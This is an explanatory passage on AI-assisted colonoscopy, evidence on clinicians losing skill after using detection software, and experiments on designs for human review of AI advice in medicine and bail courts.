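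Nobody knows how many adenomas an endoscopist misses in ordinary practice, so hospitals can't calculate her sensitivity. Instead, they use the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. If she finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients, her ADR is 30%, no matter how many each patient had. Jason Dominitz, a researcher quoted in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, says endoscopists with higher rates protect their patients better against bowel cancer and death from it.

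### More adenomas, most of them small

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. In the 22 trials that counted advanced growths, meaning cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancerous, they found them in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without it. Per 1,000 patients, endoscopists using the software found adenomas in about 80 more people, but advanced growths in only about 12 more.

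Some trials measured missed adenomas directly by examining each patient twice in a row. According to *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, the first examination missed 35.3% of the adenomas without the software and 16.1% with it. The true shares are probably higher, because both examinations miss some adenomas.

Endoscopists using the software also remove more polyps that would never have become cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports an increase of 11–39%. Each removal carries a small risk and requires laboratory work. The software adds only roughly 10 to 35 seconds per withdrawal.

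It is unclear whether the software prevents cancer. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, reviewed eight systems for the body that advises the English health service and found no data on interval cancers or deaths. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on the software in 2025 for the same reason. An analysis of US health records, described in GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026), linked the software to an interval cancer rate nearly half that of earlier practice. But other parts of care may have changed since then, and recent patients may have had less time to develop a cancer.

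Henry and East (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the ADR probably predicts later cancer because it reflects how thoroughly an endoscopist searches. If software raises the rate by boxing tiny adenomas already on the screen, the search may be no more thorough than before, so a higher ADR may not always mean fewer cancers.

They also point to a three-year Japanese study in which endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of colonoscopies without the software and 0.7% with it, and suggest that the boxes distract doctors from more serious growths. Okumura and colleagues (2026), who ran the study, answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that these figures represent only 31 and 16 cancers. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, large enough for an endoscopist to see without a box. Okumura and colleagues therefore think the two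 groups of patients differed in ways the study did not record. This seems more plausible than distraction, but only a randomised comparison with many more cancers could settle the question.

### Why routine use often shows smaller gains

Endoscopists at Stanford tried the software for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with it and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their unit stopped using it. Several recent randomised trials have also found no clear gain in the adenoma detection rate, including one in German private practices with highly experienced endoscopists. In a trial reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, a collection of conference abstracts, the rates were 54.7% with the software and 53.9% without it. Endoscopists who already find adenomas in more than half of their patients have less room to improve.

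Trials may also overstate the software's benefit because endoscopists know whether it is on. Downes and colleagues warn that people may work differently when they know someone is observing them. An endoscopist who hopes the software will succeed might search more carefully while using it.

The largest study of routine use is more favourable. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US hospitals for military veterans, where randomly selected sites received the software. The ADR rose by 4 percentage points at those sites, about half the gain in the meta-analysis, and fell slightly at the others. However, the study measured the effect of making the software available, and some endoscopists may not have used it every time.

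### What the software cannot see

The software can only mark what the camera shows, so it cannot mark a polyp behind a fold unless the endoscopist moves the camera to look there. In a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) note that current devices do not warn endoscopists when they have left part of the lining unexamined or are withdrawing the scope too quickly.

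This suggests that careful endoscopists might benefit most, and results from one hospital weakly support that. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, endoscopists with high detection rates reached 45.8% with the software and 39.2% without it, while those with low rates stayed at about 20%. But each group had only two endoscopists, and the difference in the high-rate group could be due to chance. In the German trial, by contrast, the software seemed to make the most difference to endoscopists with low rates, though that could also be due to chance.

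False alerts also limit the software's usefulness. When it draws a box around a harmless fold, the endoscopist has to look again, and this may happen many times in one examination. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that some endoscopists found the sound signal disturbing and that false markings can be exhausting. An endoscopist who has dismissed dozens of false boxes may dismiss a real polyp too quickly, as some radiologists did with correct flags on mammograms.

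### Polish endoscopists before and after the software

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced polyp detection software. The centres introduced it in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and it then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The later unaided colonoscopies came from the "off" days. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software was introduced, when staff were still getting used to it.

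The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

| Type of examination | Colonoscopies | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With the software, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, and for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (interval 0.53 to 0.89). For a patient with a 28.4% chance of having an adenoma found before the change, that means a chance of about 21.5% afterwards. The ends of the interval correspond to about 17% and 26%, so the data are consistent with anything from a small decline to a very large one.

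The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial change in either direction. Henry and East's doubt about the ADR matters less here because the software did not raise the rate in these unaided examinations. A lower rate may well mean a less thorough search.

### Lost skill, busy clinics or different patients

The researchers did not randomise the comparison between the two periods, and other things changed when the centres introduced the software. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of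 London suggests that the heavier workload alone might have led tired or hurried doctors to find fewer adenomas.

The increase may overstate how much busier the endoscopists were, because the count leaves out the screening examinations that had stopped. The researchers had no record of withdrawal times, which could have tested Osmani's explanation by showing whether doctors were hurrying.

The patients also changed. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the ADR because men have more adenomas, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for age using only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over, so some of the effect of age may remain. Patients from the waiting list may also have differed in ways nobody recorded.

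Another difficulty is that a few doctors account for much of the decline. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop that could be chance. The five women therefore account for about two thirds of the overall fall. This is weak evidence of a difference between women and men in general, because something particular to those five or their clinics could explain it. Endoscopists contributed an average of only 42 unaided colonoscopies each before the change and 34 after it, too few to assess anyone individually.

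The results on days with the software are also hard to explain by reliance alone. The researchers cite a trial in which the same device raised the ADR by about a fifth. An increase of that size from the original 28.4% would give about 34%, but the Polish endoscopists reached only 25.3% with the software. If they had merely stopped searching carefully without the software, their ADR with it should have been higher than the original rate. A real loss of skill could have lowered detection both with and without the software, but so could haste or patients with fewer adenomas.

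Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to the software. But their experience also makes it less likely that they lost their skill in that time. Osmani suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. An adenoma missed through inattention is as dangerous to the patient as one missed through lost skill, but an endoscopist could correct a habit much faster than relearn a skill.

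### Objections and the researchers' reply

Zhou, reviewing the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the researchers do not make clear whether every patient examined after the software arrived was randomly assigned to a group. She also notes that the ADR was low by American standards. It was 25.7% across all unaided examinations, and the target for US endoscopists is 35%.

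In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but dispute the alarm about it. They argue that doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task practise that part less and focus on others, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the Polish endoscopists had improved at anything else.

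In their reply, three of the Polish researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials. They also repeated the suggestion that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit. In many trials, the same endoscopists work with the software on some patients and without it on others. If using it makes them less careful without it, the unaided group does worse than it would have before the software existed. In Poland, the software seemed to add 2.9 points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but detection with it was 3.1 points lower than unaided detection had been before it was introduced. Zhou considers the suggestion about earlier trials hard to support without checking which endoscopists in each trial had already used the software.

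### Later results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen and colleagues ran a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics, with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure Norway's quality registry uses as a substitute for the adenoma detection rate (ADR).

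| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (up to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group showed a statistically significant improvement with the software. After removing the software, the researchers found no loss of skill and no lasting gain in either group.

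This is weaker evidence against the Polish result than it appears. For experienced endoscopists, the interval for the before-and-after odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which is consistent with either a fall from 28.3% to about 23% or a small rise. The inexperienced endoscopists gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, so learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

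Both results could also be correct. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software. Pedersen's co-author Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection did not decline over three years in which endoscopists worked both with and without the software. That arrangement is closer to the Polish one, so the finding is more direct evidence against a general loss of skill. But endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over three years, and Okumura and colleagues advise caution.

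Radiology has little comparable evidence. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected support from AI. The experiments with wrong advice show how radiologists read when software misleads them, not how they read without it after months of use. Of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised in 2026, only the Polish one measured unaided skill after exposure to AI, and he treats it as an early signal that needs confirmation.

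### Why results with the software can hide a decline

An endoscopist checks the software by dismissing false boxes and finding polyps it has not marked. If she gets worse at finding polyps herself, she will catch fewer of the ones the software misses, but her results with the software may barely change.

Suppose 100 adenomas appear on the screen and the software marks 80 of them. The endoscopist accepts all 80 and finds 70% of the other 20, for a total of 94. If her own detection rate falls to 50%, she finds 10 of those 20, for a total of 90. Without the software, her total would have dropped from 70 to 50. A hospital that looked only at results with the software would see a small decline and might attribute it to chance. Her loss of skill would become obvious only if the software broke down or started missing more polyps after an update.

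The same problem affects training. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that trainees could come to depend on the software, which would hide their weaknesses until it was taken away. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists' results with the software would have overstated what they could do alone.

Van de Sande and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the software off. Hospitals could do both by switching it off on random days, as the Polish centres did, but patients examined on those days would lose any benefit the software offers. Testing endoscopists on recorded videos would avoid this, but would not show whether they still move the camera carefully enough to bring hidden polyps into view.

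Such monitoring also requires many colonoscopies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the ADR from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 800 after it. With 100 in each period, roughly what one endoscopist might contribute, chance alone could move the difference by 12 percentage points in either direction. A hospital could therefore detect a decline across its whole staff long before it could tell which endoscopists were affected. It would also need to start measuring before the software arrives, because it cannot go back later to measure how well its endoscopists performed before using it.

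## Ways of arranging human review that have been tested

In most of the examples so far, reviewers saw the tool's advice along with the case and then decided. Researchers have also tried changing when people see the advice, what comes with it and which cases they review. Most of these tests took place in laboratories, and very few involved judges.

### Better than the person, worse than the tool

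In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and humans with AI. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

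In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. A company that compared only the first two figures would see a gain of 14 points and miss that the AI did better alone. Improving on unaided people is a weak test because someone who knows nothing about hotels can pass it by copying a good tool most of the time. But if the law requires a judge to decide anyway, a court can use this test to decide whether to introduce a score.

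People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46). In a test of identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI's advice. These results are discouraging for courts, since risk tools usually predict reoffending better than unaided people do. Combining people and AI also worked less well for choosing between fixed options, as judges do at bail hearings, than for creating content such as text or images.

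Results varied widely around the average, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect. The baseline is also slightly too demanding, because in a small experiment, whichever of the two did better alone may have done so partly by luck.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for and read the studies, and included 420 papers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review covers only generative AI, so it leaves out risk scores and most cancer software.

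A person and a tool together can outperform either alone only if they tend to make different mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) sets out how their errors must be related for this to happen. Current models did not meet these conditions on a range of forecasting tests, and prompting them to make different mistakes from people had little effect.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

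People who see a suggestion first may treat it as a starting point and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking reviewers for a provisional answer before they see the suggestion is meant to prevent this.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of having reviewers decide before they see the software's advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's results with the image, and eight had to give their own diagnosis first. On the findings where experts most often agree, the radiologists who saw the advice at once were right more often when it was correct (96%, against 94% for those who decided first) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Deciding first therefore reduced the influence of both good and bad advice. Overall accuracy was almost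 the same in the two groups, at 91% and 90%, while the software alone reached 94%.

The radiologists who had decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the software. Radiologists in the German screening study PRAIM changed their minds far more often after a warning, perhaps because the warnings appeared only for highly suspicious scans and required a response.

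Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI assesses a case first, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The randomised trial used 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4, and found no clear overall difference between the two orders. On written cases, doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor went first, compared with 75% without AI. The trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. Doctors did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first.

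The trial also revealed a problem with using a language model for a second opinion. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the model's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. The model had usually been given the doctor's answers, so a match between the lists was weak evidence that the doctor was right.

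Deciding first is one example of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people recruited online: deciding first, waiting 30 seconds for the advice, and having to click to see it. Participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, then chose a replacement. The advice came from a simulated AI, which gave the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

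| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once, with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Advice with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate on questions where the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on them. Forcing made almost no difference overall, so people must have done worse with it when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the averages, they chose the right ingredient in 67% of those questions with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw the advice at once. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice.

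A court could easily adopt this arrangement, because a judge can note a provisional decision before opening the score. The defendant still gets an individual decision, and nobody needs to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The note would also record what the judge would have decided without the score, information that court files normally lack. But the experiments give little reason to expect more accurate decisions unless the score is often wrong in ways the judge can recognise.

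### Explanations and confidence figures

In their 2024 review of experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. An explanation should help a reviewer find the faulty step in a tool's reasoning, and a confidence figure should show when to look for one. In the 2026 review of generative AI, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways that caused this.

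In the meal experiment, participants usually missed errors that the AI's explanation could have helped them catch. The simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, and it made mistakes when it failed to recognise the one with the most carbohydrate. Participants could have caught these mistakes by comparing the list with the picture, but only 8% of their answers on those questions named the right ingredient. Some participants also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure, but they did no better. Everyone who received advice could see an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether advice alone would have misled people less.

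Buçinca and colleagues argue that people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and seldom check each explanation. If so, the mere presence of an explanation can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. The risk should be greatest when checking takes effort and the advice is usually right.

People may also respond more to a simple signal than to the confidence figure beside it. The veterinary radiologists could see the software's confidence in every finding, and a red triangle marked those at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported 20% of the findings with a confidence of 55–59%, but 48% of those at 60–65%. The two ranges are so close that the triangle probably accounts for most of the jump. A court that prints both a "high risk" label and a percentage could see the same effect around the label's cutoff.

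These results come from laboratory studies, mostly of lay people, although heat maps did not help radiologists reading mammograms either. In court, an explanation would be most useful for finding factual errors in the record, because a judge can do this without knowing how the defendant would behave if released. It would be much less useful for judging whether the score's weights suit this defendant.

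### Letting the tool decide some cases

A hospital could let the software decide the cases where it is more reliable than doctors and send doctors the rest, instead of having a person review everything. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues developed a method for this, called CoDoC, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; journal version 2023). It works with existing software without changing it.

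CoDoC learns from past cases in which three things are known: the software's confidence score, the clinicians' decision without the software, and whether the patient had the disease. For each score, it estimates whether the software or the clinicians did better, given the weight the hospital gives to sensitivity and specificity. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cases do not skew them.

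Suppose a hospital has past scans from 100 women with cancer and 1,000 without it, and considers a missed cancer as bad as 20 false alarms. The software flags every scan in the top two bands and clears the others.

| Software's score | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Effect of letting radiologists decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2 | 700 | 1 more cancer found, 30 more false alarms | Software |
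| Just below the threshold | 8 | 150 | 5 more cancers found, 20 more false alarms | Radiologists |
| Just above the threshold | 20 | 120 | 3 more cancers missed, 100 fewer false alarms | Radiologists |
| Very high | 70 | 30 | 10 more cancers missed, 20 fewer false alarms | Software |

In the band just above the threshold, the three cancers the radiologists miss count as 60 false alarms, but they prevent 100 false alarms, so they should decide those cases. Alone, the software would find 90 cancers with 150 false alarms, and the radiologists would find 83 cancers with 80 false alarms. When the scans are divided this way, the software and radiologists together find 92 cancers with 70 false alarms, and the radiologists read only 298 of the 1,100 scans.

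Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women. When it sent uncertain scans to ordinary double reading, specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for double reading of every scan. Sensitivity was about the same, and the number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

The results for tuberculosis were less consistent. The researchers combined radiologists' decisions on chest X-rays from Bangladesh with each of five commercial products. CoDoC improved on three products but not on the two most accurate. To see whether a better rule might have worked, the researchers let a more flexible version learn from the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage, but even this version gained almost nothing. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying radiologists to read cases where they are unlikely to improve on the software.

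These results were simulated from decisions that clinicians had already made. Google DeepMind (2023), where some of the researchers worked, called the medical setting hypothetical. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the uncertain scans might read them differently. The Swedish trial MASAI tested a milder form of sorting in real screening, in which at least one radiologist read every scan. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that, for chest X-rays, dividing cases between radiologists and AI would be better than giving radiologists AI assistance on every case.

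Courts would find this much harder to adopt. They could not fill in a table like the one above, because they don't know which jailed defendants would have reoffended if released. The method would also jail the people with the highest scores on the basis of the score alone, but Wisconsin requires reasons besides the score for a sentence, and European law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

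A court could automatically release people with very low scores and give everyone else a hearing. Nobody would go to jail without an individual decision, and the court would learn how everyone it released automatically behaved. Under Louisiana's parole law, by contrast, a score alone can deny a prisoner a hearing but can't release him.

### Giving advice only where it should help

Another option leaves every decision to the person but shows the advice only when it is likely to improve on the person's own answer. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 people recruited online. Participants estimated the risk that each of 50 defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew the outcomes.

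The participant first entered an estimate. A second program then used that estimate, the risk score and the facts of the case to predict whether the estimate or the score was closer to the truth. If it predicted that the score was closer, the participant saw the score and could revise the estimate. The program was trained on 6,250 estimates that 250 people made in an earlier experiment.

The researchers graded each estimate by subtracting the squared error from 1. If a participant estimates a defendant's risk at 80% and he breaks the terms, the error is 0.2 and the grade is 0.96. The table also shows errors when any estimate above 30% counts as "high risk".

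| When participants saw the score | Average grade | Share of harmless defendants rated high risk | Share of violators rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the program predicted it would help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

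People earned better grades with the program's choices than when they saw the score every time, and they came close to the score's own grade of about 0.80. The result in the last row can't be achieved in practice because it requires knowing the outcome in advance, but it shows how much a better program might add.

Selective advice improved grades but also changed the mix of errors. About a third of the defendants broke the terms of their release. Per 1,000 defendants, participants rated about 100 fewer compliant defendants as high risk with selective advice than with constant advice, but about 30 more violators as low risk. A court that considers a mistaken release more than about three times as bad as a mistaken detention would prefer constant advice at this cutoff.

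People were also more likely to follow advice when they saw it rarely. When the score shown differed from their own estimate, they adopted it exactly in 74% of cases, compared with 31% when they saw it every time. Those who always saw the score began to imitate it. The score was never zero, and they almost stopped giving estimates of zero, even though people without advice did so about one time in ten and were unusually accurate when they did.

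All the evidence comes from lay people, and judges might respond differently. The arrangement preserves a right to an individual decision, but the program has to be trained on outcomes, which a court has only for people it released. Lawyers could reasonably object to a score that the court calculates and then hides. A judge who knew how the program worked might also take a hidden score as a sign of approval, although the program's choices were wrong about a quarter of the time. The similar rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues derived for Dane County offered only a small gain.

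### Planted errors, written reasons and override records

Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. A hospital could test its radiologists similarly by adding old scans with deliberately wrong advice to their ordinary work. The experiments with wrong advice on mammograms used this method in a laboratory. They measured how often radiologists accept errors, but not whether regular testing helps them catch more.

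A test that plants errors in the software's advice must also include correct advice, because a radiologist who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It also needs many cases, because if a radiologist catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

A test of whether judges notice false scores would have to use closed or invented cases, because nobody should put a false score into a real defendant's file. It is also unclear what would count as a wrong score, since a 40% risk estimate may be right even if the defendant doesn't reoffend. Testers could plant a wrong birth date or another person's conviction to see whether judges catch mistakes in the record, but this would not show whether judges can tell when an accurate record gives a misleading prediction.

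Requiring a written reason for each override is meant to stop careless ones, but it also adds work to justified ones and could discourage them. Virginia's judges generally had to give written reasons for diverting an offender against the tool's advice, and some still did so. This evidence comes from routine practice without a comparison group, so we can't tell from it what effect the requirement had. Asking judges to name the fact that the score left out would be more informative, because the court could then check whether that fact predicts missed court dates.

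An institution has to match overrides with later outcomes to find out whether they were right. Screening programmes can match them with later cancer diagnoses, as the London study of dismissed flags did. Agencies would need such figures under Green's proposal that they show their oversight works before adopting a tool.

A bail court would see outcomes when a judge overrode the tool to release someone, but not when she overrode it to jail someone. The average judge in the mid-Atlantic city heard about 600 cases. At the average override rates, she would release about 50 people whom the tool recommended detaining and jail about 60 whom it recommended releasing. If 15 of the 50 got into trouble, the underlying rate for people she released against the tool's recommendation could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%. Sending her this record could make her decisions worse, because every failure in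 it would come from a release, and she could make her record look better by jailing more people.

A court could avoid this by comparing judges at the same release rate, as Angelova and colleagues did, and reporting results for the whole court. To find out whether its judges decide better with the score, the court could also withhold it in a random share of cases, as Dane County did. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes the Dane County study as the first real-world field experiment of its kind.
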